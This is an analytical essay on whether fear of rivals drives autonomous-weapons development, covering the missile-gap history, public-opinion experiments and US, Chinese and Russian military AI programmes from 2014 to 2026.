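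Embarrassment may have led analysts to make first one error and then the opposite one. Wohlstetter thought that they overestimated Soviet ICBMs after Sputnik partly because they had been too slow to foresee the first tests, and then underestimated them after the missile gap had made alarm look foolish. The 1957 change in their forecast of when the Soviets would have usable ICBMs fits this explanation. The forecast they abandoned, 1960 or 1961, was better than its replacement by their own 1960 estimate, which put the first few usable missiles around January 1960.

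He also disputed the idea that overestimating a rival leads to a build-up. He argued that a large enough threat can make a response look pointless, and that every government has other uses for its money. He mocked a 1958 study whose logic led to the West building half a million missiles, which would have cost more than America's entire national income. He also showed that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen steeply since 1956 to 1961. But those were the years of the bomber and missile gaps, and much of the decline came while the forecasts were too low. His figures therefore fit the view that beliefs about a rival affect what a country builds, but they also fit the possibility that the United States had simply finished buying its first generation of missiles.

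### Which alarms people remember

Belfield wrote his essay to warn people who work on AI. They reminded him uncomfortably of the RAND analysts of the 1950s, who worked through the night and felt they were saving the world. Ellsberg and a colleague didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield worries that equally clever people will become convinced of an "AGI gap" and call for a crash programme costing about $84 billion a year, even though the rival may not be racing.

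He advises them to check that they are really in a race, to be suspicious when officials insist on secrecy, and to remember that such programmes can't succeed without scientists. He adds that AI researchers' opposition to autonomous weapons has "meaningfully slowed" the American drive towards them. His evidence is a survey of researchers' opinions, which shows that they object but doesn't show that the Pentagon slowed down.

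One reader complained that the essay rested on two cases of overestimation and mentioned underestimation only in passing. The United States, for example, had underestimated the Soviet Union when it expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield agreed that his two cases could not establish a pattern. He had chosen them because they were memorable, and he said he would like somebody to study which mistake is more common.

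Such a study would need more than the famous cases, because the cases they leave out are mostly those in which analysts were about right. The missile gap led to confessions from people who had believed in it and to what Wohlstetter called "a substantial academic industry". Unpleasant surprises such as Sputnik are also well remembered. An accurate warning about a rival's new artillery doesn't attract this kind of attention.

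A good warning can also look false in hindsight. If an alarm leads a government to arm and its rival then gives up, historians will find that the feared weapon never appeared. This doesn't explain the missile gap. The analysts concluded in September 1961 that Soviet leaders had chosen a small first force in about 1958, probably because the missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely. Still, because a warning can prevent the weapon it predicts, nobody can measure how often fear is mistaken just by counting weapons that never appeared.

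### What satellites could settle

These cases suggest that an estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten or more when analysts have to infer a rival's forces from what it could build or ought to want. Like the 1957 estimate of 500 missiles, a claim that China could field a million autonomous drones by some date may be a fair measure of what its factories could produce but a poor forecast of what it will field. The cases don't show, however, that a Terminator gap is probably imaginary.

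Satellites could settle the missile count because ICBM sites were large and fixed, took many months to build, and looked like the ones at the test range. Satellites can still help with drones by photographing factories, airfields and the larger aircraft, but they can't photograph software. Bluffing is also easier with autonomous drones than it was with bombers. The Soviets needed real bombers for their air show, but Missy Cummings warns that a hidden pilot may be all it takes to make a convincing video of an autonomous drone.

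Belfield suggests watching for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and tracking computing power and government spending. Those signs might reveal a huge project to build AGI, but they would be much less useful for detecting targeting software that runs on a small chip, like the one in the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia. Captured drones are better evidence, but each reveals only the software it carried when captured, and in peacetime there are few to capture. Spies may be the closest substitute for satellites, but they can't survey nearly as much territory.

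The most important difference may be that failing to find autonomous weapons is weak evidence that a rival has none. In 1960 the U.S. Army could argue that if the Soviet Union had hundreds of ICBMs, somebody should have found a launch site. An analyst who finds no sign of autonomous targeting in a rival's drones can't make the same argument, because a drone that has the software may look exactly like one that doesn't.

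## Does hearing about rivals change public support?

According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Americans are three times as likely to say that China is more advanced in developing AI as to say that the United States is, though many aren't sure. Scharre, by contrast, assumed that the leading companies were American. Pew asked about AI in general, not weapons, but its poll suggests that Americans would be receptive to a warning about a Terminator gap.

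Researchers can test whether hearing about rivals changes public support by telling some randomly chosen people that other countries are developing autonomous weapons and telling the rest nothing. If the people who were told are more willing to have their own country build them, and the difference is too large to be chance, the news caused it. American experiments and polls fairly consistently find that people become more willing, but it is less clear whether fear is the reason.

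### News about rivals and allies

The most direct recent test is *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), a survey of 2,500 people in the United States. Respondents who learned that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons became more supportive of such weapons. The researchers conclude that security concerns can override people's opposition to weapons they regard as taboo.

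But news that allies were developing the weapons also raised support, and Americans have little reason to fear a British or French drone. People may have taken an ally's programme as a sign that the weapons work, that respectable countries find them acceptable, or that the allies had seen a threat. The first two explanations have nothing to do with a gap, so the experiment provides stronger evidence that support depends on other countries' programmes than that it depends on fear of rivals.

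DiGiuseppe and colleagues also found that hearing about competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Someone can therefore hear about a rival's weapons, want the United States to build its own, and still want a treaty as much as before. This is close to the position of Hill and Gerras, who want to build the weapons partly to gain a role in negotiations.

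A Gallup poll suggests how large the change in support might be. Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 39% supported and 48% opposed the United States developing autonomous weapons that use AI. When asked to suppose that other nations developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Strong support rose from 12% to 25%.

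This is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised experiment. If the same people answered both questions, they could see what had changed and may have felt expected to give a different answer. The scenario was also hypothetical, and although the Axios headline named China, Gallup's account refers only to "other nations". Still, the scenario is closer to a gap than news that rivals are working on the weapons, because it supposes that rivals developed them first.

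Support also depends on what people think "developing" a weapon means. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults that offered a middle option. In it, 49% wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and only 21% favoured deployment. Selva had suggested something similar to the Senate. Someone with that view might tell Gallup that they oppose developing the weapons, then switch when a rival has them, without ever wanting them deployed. Some of the 53% may therefore support only research, as a precaution.

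### An older experiment and a dispute about conscience

Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the update of the Pentagon's directive, ran the best-known early experiment. He published it in *Research & Politics* in 2016, while a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. He was responding to a 2013 survey by Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, in which 26% of Americans supported fully autonomous weapons and a majority opposed them.

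Horowitz (2016) describes a survey experiment in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*. One group answered a question about the weapons without any context, while others first read a reason to want them, such as protecting American troops. He also told some people that the weapons were more effective than other weapons and told others that they were not. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and he concluded that public opposition "is contextual".

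In a later talk at Colgate University, Horowitz said that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. That claim is too strong, because in Gallup's more recent poll, nearly a third of Americans opposed the weapons even if other nations had built them first.

Horowitz used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country. He notes that participants given no context answered similarly to those in Carpenter's survey, which is some reassurance about the sample. He did not test a scenario in which the weapons were definitely worse than the alternatives, because Carpenter had already found opposition and he wanted to know what might weaken it. The experiment was therefore better suited to finding ways to raise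 support than to lower it.

The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" where treaties leave gaps, and Human Rights Watch had used it to argue against autonomous weapons. Horowitz inferred from the survey results that it was too early to say that public opposition made the weapons violate the clause. Carpenter disputed this in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Replying to Horowitz's defence, she said he had in effect asked people to "turn their consciences off long enough to answer your survey questions", because he had told them about military necessity but not about civilian deaths or the long-term effects on war.

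Her objection is good if the question is what people think is right. It matters less for the arms-race argument, which is about what people will accept when told that their soldiers are in danger or that a rival is ahead. Officials asking for money for a weapon are unlikely to give a balanced account either.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons are probably much harder to persuade than others. Horowitz and Maxey argue in *Morally opposed?* (2026) that the stability of people's attitudes depends on how strong their moral conviction is and whether they object to the weapons themselves or to the likely results of using them. A person who fears that a drone will hit the wrong target might accept a more accurate one, or decide that a rival's drone is the greater danger. But someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill has no obvious reason to change their mind if China builds one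 that does.

### Messages about a race with China

If news about rivals raises support, a warning about the race itself might lower it. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Each person in the treatment groups read one of three short news articles, while a control group read none, according to GovAI's chapter on the experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*.

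| Article's message | Person quoted | Effect on support for investing in military AI |
|---|---|---|
| The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | Little or none |
| A US-China arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Agreement fell by 27% |
| The same risk of war, with an appeal to use AI for the good of all people | Stephen Hawking | Little or none |

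Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI so it doesn't fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race". The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even at the cost of some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so people's views on investment barely predicted their views on cooperation. This fits the newer finding that competition from other countries doesn't change support for global limits.

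The experiment can't show how people react when they first hear that China is racing. Everyone, including the control group, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with both countries spending billions on systems that included autonomous weapons. The statement about investment also mentioned falling behind China. People who read the official's call to stay ahead had already heard most of it. This may partly explain why the call appeared to persuade nobody, while a warning about war appeared to work.

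The result for the Musk article is also hard to interpret. Hawking's article described the same danger and had little effect, so the difference might come from the speaker, the appeal to humanity or chance. Musk's public image has changed a great deal since 2018, so the same article might have a different effect today. These results show at most that talk of an arms race does not always increase support for arming, and can reduce it if people hear about the risk of war as well as the rival.

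### Outside the United States

An arms race needs at least two countries, so it matters whether people in China respond to American weapons as Americans respond to Chinese ones. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Overall support was highest in China.

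They tested support for using the weapons against different enemies, but not the effect of learning that an enemy was building its own. A person could care a great deal about who has the weapon even if the choice of target makes no difference to them.

In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026). Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. The lowest-rated use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average score fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

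Their results give mixed support to the idea that fear of rivals makes people favour military AI. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive, but the link was weak. Each extra point of distrust went with at most 0.05 points more support, so the gap between the most and least trusting people was only about 0.3 points. Trust in China had no clear link with support in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States. People with more confidence in international rules were also more supportive, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

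People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more in favour of military AI, again contrary to expectations. Jungherr and colleagues suggest this might reflect the security dilemma, since someone who thinks AI is dangerous may not want a rival to be the only one with it. They also say that such people may simply see AI as more important. Their survey can't separate the two explanations, because they asked everyone the same questions and did not vary what people heard about rivals.

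The best predictor of support was a belief that AI is good for society. Each point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point of willingness to use military force. This could help explain the Chinese results. In a survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm (Corvino and Li, 2024, *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*). Chinese respondents may support military AI because they like AI rather than because they fear the United States. Some may also hesitate to tell a pollster that they object to weapons their government might want.

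### The film image

Carpenter tested whether the film image frightens people into opposing the weapons. She reports that people in her 2013 survey disliked the weapons equally whether they were called "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons."

She and Kevin Young describe a later experiment in Good Authority, a political science publication. Some participants answered questions about science fiction before giving their views on autonomous weapons. According to results quoted by Bleeding Cool, an entertainment news site, people who had seen a lot of science-fiction films were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first. The order of the questions had no such effect on the population as a whole.

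If anything, thinking about killer robots in films makes some people more opposed, while news about other countries' weapons makes people more supportive. An official who warns of a Terminator gap brings up both ideas at once. These experiments tested them separately, so they can't show which would have the stronger effect. But the news affected ordinary respondents, while the films affected only keen fans, so if such a warning increases support, the word "gap" is a more likely cause than "Terminator".

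### From opinion to weapons

These experiments measure what people say shortly after reading a few sentences. They don't show whether the change lasts a month or survives an argument with someone who disagrees. They also don't show that a government buys more weapons or buys them sooner. Horowitz describes most people as poorly informed about foreign policy and open to influence from whoever frames the issue. If so, public support may follow a government's decision to build weapons instead of causing it.

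Public reluctance also has limited power to stop a programme. In August 2025 the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland found bipartisan majority support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* reports a 2026 poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, in which 75% wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force. The Pentagon still asked Congress for billions of dollars for drones and autonomy.

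The views of officers and officials matter more than the public's and may differ from them. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other Americans, with the strongest opposition among active-duty troops. But most troops don't decide what the Pentagon buys. The officials who do already receive intelligence about China and Russia, so a sentence in a survey would tell them little. Unlike members of the public, they also have careers and budgets at stake.

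Public opinion can still matter at elections, where a candidate could campaign on a gap in autonomous weapons, as Kennedy did on the missile gap. Researchers could use a survey to find out whether the warning won support, but they would need the record of budgets and decisions to tell whether the winner then built anything that the Pentagon had not already planned.

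## What governments built, and why, from 2014 to 2026

American, Chinese and Russian military programmes since 2014 offer some evidence that fear of rivals makes governments hurry, but the fear was seldom about autonomous weapons and more often about a rival's missiles, jamming or general progress. A decision can be a reaction to a rival only if it came after something the rival did. The case for a reaction is stronger if official documents name the rival and the pace changed afterwards, and weaker if other causes would have led to the same decision.

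### The Third Offset

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched what became the Third Offset Strategy on 15 November 2014, in a speech at the Reagan Library in California. He wanted new technologies to preserve American military supremacy for twenty years "in the face of Russian and Chinese challenges", as Breaking Defense (2014) put it. These included robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and 3D printing, according to The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014). Nextgov's *Hagel outlines DOD 'innovation initiative'* (2014) also attributes the strategy to uncertain budgets and a realisation that the Pentagon needed private companies to keep up with technology.

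The Pentagon was worried about rivals' guided weapons, not autonomous ones. In a December 2015 speech, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Hagel's deputy said the American lead was shrinking mainly because two large states were spending heavily to match its guided missiles and bombs. He also blamed 14 years of war in the Middle East, which had made the Pentagon slow to adapt. He dated the return of great-power competition to December 2013, when China began building up land in the South China Sea, and March 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. Hagel spoke within a year of both events.

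The United States turned to autonomy because its lead in missiles was shrinking. Robert Work described the problem as getting American forces into a region where the enemy could fire missiles as accurately and as far as they could, and then fighting there under jamming and cyber attack. In Eliason's *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (2017), he recalled that the Defense Science Board had advised the Pentagon to put AI and autonomous systems into its "battle networks", which connect sensors, commanders and weapons.

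The Pentagon's turn to autonomy was also the latest step in a much longer exchange. In 1977 the United States demonstrated new guided weapons in a project called Assault Breaker. Work said the Soviets held a big exercise based on what they thought had happened, and that it "really shook them up". By his account, China and Russia later tried to match those guided weapons, and the Pentagon turned to autonomy because they were succeeding. The two sides were reacting to each other with a different weapon each time, so a search limited to autonomous weapons built in response to other autonomous weapons would miss this exchange.

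The pace changed only a little at first. Work told Eliason that the Pentagon, which was spending about $600 billion a year, had put about $25 billion into demonstrations and early development over three years. He said nobody had yet seen major changes in its programme. Some of this development would probably have happened without China or Russia, because companies were advancing AI and, as Work said, their advances would be available to everybody. But commercial progress doesn't explain why the Pentagon wanted a new strategy in 2014 in particular.

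### Gerasimov's robots

In his 2015 speech, Work warned about rivals' autonomous weapons. He said adversaries were "already contemplating this move" and that China was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy. He then quoted General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, who thought somebody might soon create a "fully roboticized unit" that could conduct military operations independently. Defense One (2015) reported that the Pentagon was "rushing to keep up" with Russian and Chinese efforts, and that Russia was trying to develop robots with this kind of independence.

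The forecast Work quoted closely matches a sentence in an article Gerasimov published in February 2013, which HuffPost carried in a translation by Robert Coalson. Gerasimov went on to ask how Russia should fight "under such conditions", what it should use "against a robotized enemy", and what sort of robots it needed. He was at least partly worried about having to fight a robotic unit, and he did not announce a plan to build one. Elsewhere in the article he discussed American methods of war, from the 1991 Gulf War to "global strike", the idea of hitting targets almost anywhere on Earth within hours.

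Work also said that Russia was preparing to fight on a robotic battlefield, which is a fair summary of the passage. But the passage was distorted when a possible future unit, which might belong to an enemy, was presented as a Russian project that the Pentagon had to keep up with. Work's alarm had some basis, since Gerasimov wanted Russia to "outstrip" the leading countries instead of copying them. Still, the episode resembles the spiral that Jervis described, because a Russian general worried about enemy robots and an American official cited that worry as a reason to build robots.

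Work used the quotation to support the Third Offset 13 months after Hagel launched it, so the quotation can't show that fear of Russian robots started the strategy.

### What Russia managed to build

In 2014, Russian planners set an ambitious target of making 30% of Russia's combat power autonomous by 2025, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express published as *Mutually automated destruction* (2026). It is hard to know what meeting that target would involve, since there is no agreed way to measure a share of combat power.

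By 2018 Russia was testing the Uran-9, an uncrewed armed ground vehicle, in Syria, where it lost its signal and missed targets. Losing the signal was a serious problem because the vehicle depended on a remote human operator. Three years after Work's speech, the Uran-9 was failing even under remote control and was far from conducting operations independently. Jamestown Foundation's *Is Russia on the Doorstep of the Seventh Military Revolution?* found a similar contrast in Russian writing on the subject. Western researchers had an "over-theorized" idea of an autonomous revolution, while Russian efforts were mainly practical.

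Russia had reasons to want robots that had little to do with a race. RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition* describes a growing view among Russian strategists that AI and robotics could provide a fairly cheap force that would make an enemy's expensive weapons a waste of money. The American offsets were based on much the same reasoning. RAND also mentions the poor performance and low morale of Russian troops in Ukraine, which would make machines more attractive whatever the Americans were building.

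But Russia also had a real gap to close. *Battle Robots Rivalry and the Future of War*, published by Russia in Global Affairs, notes that the United States and Israel had long led in the military use of unmanned systems. In 2017, President Vladimir Putin said that Russia needed effective military robots of its own.

### China's long plan

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. The plan came almost three years after Hagel's speech, so China could have been responding to the Third Offset, but the timing is weak evidence of that because the Chinese military was also following its own modernisation plan.

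Sam Bresnick and colleagues at Georgetown University describe that plan in *China’s AI Arsenal* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs. It has three overlapping phases:

- Mechanization gave the military the modern ships, tanks and aircraft it had lacked.
- Informatization connected them through data links and communications networks.
- Intelligentization, the current phase, adds AI.

Chinese strategists expect AI to change war as much as mechanization did in the Second World War. They think each side will try to paralyse the other by attacking the points that hold its forces together, such as command centres and supply hubs, and that AI will help find those points. According to Bresnick and colleagues, Beijing believes that whichever military adopts AI better will gain a major advantage. That belief gives a government a reason to hurry even if it doesn't know of a particular American programme.

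The researchers examined thousands of public requests for technology that the Chinese military had made to companies and laboratories over the previous three years. The military wanted drone swarms that could identify, track and coordinate attacks on targets, along with underwater vehicles, robotic dogs and software for targeting satellites. Many of the requests had short deadlines, which allowed quick and fairly cheap experiments.

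Some of the Chinese military's requests closely resemble American programmes. Like the Pentagon, it wanted large numbers of small, cheap drones. It also wanted a network much like the one the Pentagon is developing to connect the commanders, troops and weapons of its different services. China may have copied these ideas, or the two militaries may have reached the same conclusions because both had access to similar commercial technology and were studying the war in Ukraine. Other requests, such as those for AI that predicts social unrest abroad, have less in common with the American programmes the researchers discuss.

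Bresnick and colleagues also found a domestic cause. China's leaders don't trust their military's chain of command and hope AI can make up for officers' lack of combat experience. Hill and Gerras had argued that distrust of the army would push authoritarian rulers towards autonomous weapons. The finding gives their view some support, although it concerns software that advises commanders more than weapons that choose targets.

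The researchers conclude that the Chinese military "is delivering", but a request for a swarm is stronger evidence of an army's intentions than of its capabilities. They also list serious obstacles. Training military AI requires data that isn't on the internet, such as classified images of weapons and the electronic signatures of radars, and China has fought too little to collect much of it. Swarm operators also have to learn to avoid destroying their own side's drones. The researchers think the United States still leads in computing power, technical talent and operational experience, but that China can keep the gap narrow.

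### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a much clearer case of armed forces changing their weapons because of an opponent. Russian jamming was causing trouble before the full-scale invasion. In 2015, Work said that it had made Ukrainian drones "drop out of the sky", and that artillery hit Ukrainian commanders within minutes of their using a radio. By then, American engineers were modifying a guided bomb to keep working without GPS.

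Ukraine faced a larger and richer enemy in 2022 and improvised with cheap technology. Its soldiers flew hobby racing drones into Russian positions, and Times reporters found that these drones eventually killed more people than artillery did. Some of the drones gained autonomous functions. Russia's Lancet attack drone, originally piloted by a human, now also has autonomous targeting features. Two American officials told the Times that Russia was building Lancets that could circle and select targets autonomously.

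Jamming encourages armies to develop autonomous weapons even if the enemy has none. Software that can follow a target lets a drone finish its attack after the pilot loses contact, and better software lets it find a target by itself. An army can see the military value of each improvement from the number of drones it is losing, without an intelligence estimate.

The forces in Ukraine therefore reacted strongly to each other, but they were responding to jamming and losses they had experienced rather than to a gap they believed existed. The war also gave other governments their own reason to buy drones. Horowitz told the Times that Ukraine had been "a laboratory for the world", so it is hard to attribute later American programmes to China alone.

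### Replicator

The Pentagon named China when it launched Replicator in August 2023, a year and a half after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) describes a plan to field thousands of cheap, autonomous vehicles by 2026 "to keep pace with China". Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, gave the project 24 months, which was fast for the Pentagon. But Bajak found that its funding was uncertain and its details vague.

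Hicks also complained about the "too-slow shift" of American military innovation towards systems that are "small, smart, cheap, and many". An official could make that complaint even if China had no drones, and of the four adjectives only "smart" concerns autonomy. The Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects at the time, and most of those in use helped people do their jobs. "There's no AI running around on its own," Missy Cummings told Bajak. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether officials were reviewing any fully autonomous weapon for use.

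Replicator may also have encouraged China. The Pentagon announced that it would buy thousands of cheap drones to keep up with China, and the Chinese military asked for large numbers of similar drones in roughly the same period. If the announcement prompted those requests, American fear of China led China to do something that seemed to justify the fear. But the published findings don't show whether the requests came before or after Hicks's announcement, and the war in Ukraine could have inspired both.

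### The Beijing parade and the Fury

The best direct evidence that fear of a gap sped up an American programme comes from a parade in Beijing in September 2025. China displayed several models of drones designed to fly into battle beside fighter jets, as Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un watched. Three unnamed American defence and intelligence officials told the Times that the Pentagon had concluded its combat drones were behind China's. They said Russia also seemed to be ahead in building factories for advanced drones.

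Officials then pressed American companies to do more. In March 2026 Anduril, a California company, began making a similar-looking drone called Fury at a new factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official said this was part of an effort to close the gap with China.

Fury is much older than the parade. According to The War Zone's *The Rise Of Fury*, a small North Carolina company, Blue Force Technologies, first conceived it in the late 2010s as a low-flying reconnaissance drone. The Air Force had no requirement for one, but someone at a briefing suggested an aircraft to play the enemy in pilot training. The company redesigned the drone with its own money and small Air Force contracts in 2019 and 2020, and won larger contracts in March 2022. The U.S. Air Force also traces Fury to this training programme, called Bandit.

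A rival did influence Fury's design, because the Air Force wanted a stand-in for the most modern enemy jets, such as China's J-20. But the J-20 has a pilot, and the Air Force wanted a cheap imitation of it rather than a match for a Chinese drone. The Air Force wasn't especially committed to the project, and abandoned it in 2023 after cancelling its requirement for training drones, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Buys Advanced UAV Jet Designer Blue Force Technologies*. Anduril bought Blue Force that September and revived the aircraft for combat. By 2024, the Air Force had picked Anduril and General Atomics as finalists in its competition to build drones that accompany fighters, according to The War Zone's *Anduril’s YFQ-44 Fury ‘Fighter’ Drone Has Flown*.

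Anduril also announced its Ohio factory before the parade, by more than seven months, in January 2025, and was already aiming to start production in July 2026. Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio* dates the first Fury built there to 27 July 2026, 557 days after the announcement.

So the parade can explain only why production began in March instead of July, and there are other possible reasons for that:

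- The Air Force expected to make a production decision in the 2026 fiscal year, as Defense One's *Anduril* (2026) reports from an interview with a company executive. A firm with a working production line would probably look like a safer choice.
- The war in Iran was using up American munitions, which made the factory more urgent, according to Axios' *Massive Anduril weapons plant preps for production* (2026).
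- The plant was simple to start. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) describes about 30 workers at 22 workstations, with no robots, assembling an aircraft whose parts are 94% commercially available.

Three months also sounds more impressive than it was, because the first aircraft came off the line at the end of July, the month in which production was originally due to start. Anduril began production before the Air Force had chosen a winner or said how many aircraft it would buy, so the company was taking a commercial risk as well as responding to a call from officials.

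The evidence that the parade alarmed the Pentagon comes from three anonymous officials, only one of whom connected the alarm with Fury's schedule. Defence officials who want more drones also have a reason to say that China is ahead. The parade may still have alarmed the Pentagon as much as the officials claimed, and it could have had larger effects that are harder to trace, such as on the request for drone money the following April.

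### What a display can show

An analyst watching a parade can learn that a country has built at least a model of an aircraft, roughly how big it is, and how many designs the country wants to show off, but not how well the aircraft flies, how many are in service or what its software can do. At an air show in Zhuhai in 2016, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison, but it showed them destroying a missile launcher only in a separate animated film.

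The Beijing parade and Anduril's factory don't show whether the new drones can choose and attack targets without a person. Anduril announced Fury's first semi-autonomous flight only in February 2026. The gap that worried officials may therefore have been in uncrewed jets rather than in autonomous weapons. The Times reporters also wrote that it was unclear which country was furthest ahead.

Chinese analysts have the same difficulty with American displays. The Times reports that American, Chinese and Russian operatives watch one another's factories, military displays and arms deals. Shortly before production began, Anduril showed reporters a largely empty building with a model of Fury inside. The company hoped to make 150 aircraft a year eventually, but its initial goal was about 50, and it had no orders for 150. A Chinese analyst who reported that America would soon have 150 new drones a year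 would be mistaking the capacity Anduril hoped to reach for the number it was expected to build.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, four months after the parade, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", and that the Pentagon had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

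"Alignment" usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define it or explain how he had compared the two risks. His sentence makes no exception for weapons, although the strategy also covers office software, where mistakes are usually less dangerous. One of his seven leading projects, "Swarm Forge", is for finding new ways to fight with and against AI.

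Hegseth also told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and set up a board that could waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech that month he called such barriers "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Scharre fears that talk of a race will put this kind of pressure on testing, and Hegseth himself used the phrase "AI arms race".

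However, Hegseth did not name China or Russia in his memo, and he wanted the military to "build on its lead over our adversaries" in adopting AI. A few months earlier, according to the Times, Pentagon officials had decided that American combat drones were behind. Both can be true, because a country can lead in AI software and lag in drones. But if officials call for speed whether they think they are ahead or behind, belief in a gap can't be the whole explanation. A country that is ahead may still hurry because it fears losing its lead.

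Commercial progress explains some of the haste. Hegseth wrote that innovation by American companies was fuelling the race, and he wanted the military to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. That deadline depends on when American companies release their models, so it would make as much sense if China released none.

### Anthropic's limits

In his strategy, Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would not let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon rejected those limits and Hegseth ordered officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

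Both sides of the dispute invoked other countries. Hegseth's strategy had justified the new contract terms as part of a race in which delay was the greater danger. Bresnick and colleagues countered that the Pentagon was shutting out a leading AI company when it needed such companies to stay ahead of China. Human Rights Watch worried that other countries would follow the United States. None of these arguments depends on whether China or Russia already has a particular autonomous weapon.

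Hegseth's memo contains no passage removing the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, although Human Rights Watch says the memo "apparently removed" it. The memo does order officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the new strategy. The requirement is a department policy, so it could change later.

### The episodes compared

The last column of the table is the most uncertain because it depends on what governments would have done if their rivals had acted differently.

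| Episode | After a rival's move? | Do official documents name the rival? | Did the pace change? | Would other causes have produced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Offset, 2014 | Yes, after rivals' missile build-ups and the seizure of Crimea | Yes, China and Russia | A little at first | Partly, through commercial AI |
| Russian military robots, 2013–2018 | Yes, the US and Israel already led | Gerasimov discussed American methods of war | An ambitious target, but poor results in Syria | Partly, as a cheap answer to expensive weapons |
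| China's intelligentized warfare, from 2017 | Yes, but as a phase of a longer plan | Unclear, though some requests resemble American programmes | Yes, with many short projects | Probably much of it |
| Autonomous drones in Ukraine, from 2022 | Yes, after jamming and heavy losses | They were at war with each other | Yes, quickly | Probably not so fast |
| Replicator, 2023 | No single Chinese move, but after Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Yes, China | A 24-month deadline, with uncertain funding | Probably, because of Ukraine |
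| Fury's early production, 2026 | Yes, after the Beijing parade | No, only unnamed officials did | By about three months | The aircraft and factory, yes; the early start, possibly |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | Yes, but it cites no particular move | No, only "adversaries" | Hegseth ordered it to | Probably much of it, through commercial AI |

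## Does racing make war or accidents more likely?

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth judged that moving too slowly was more dangerous than fielding imperfect AI, but haste with autonomous weapons could do harm in three ways. Armies might field weapons without testing them properly. Opposing machines might start fighting and escalate faster than people could stop them. And a government might attack first because it was afraid to wait.

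### Unfinished testing

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the US Air Force hurried its first Minuteman missiles into service at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks, so a single crew could physically have launched them without authority, though none did. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) recount this in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, drawing on research by the political scientist Scott Sagan. The episode is good evidence that haste can remove safeguards, but it doesn't show how often that leads to disaster.

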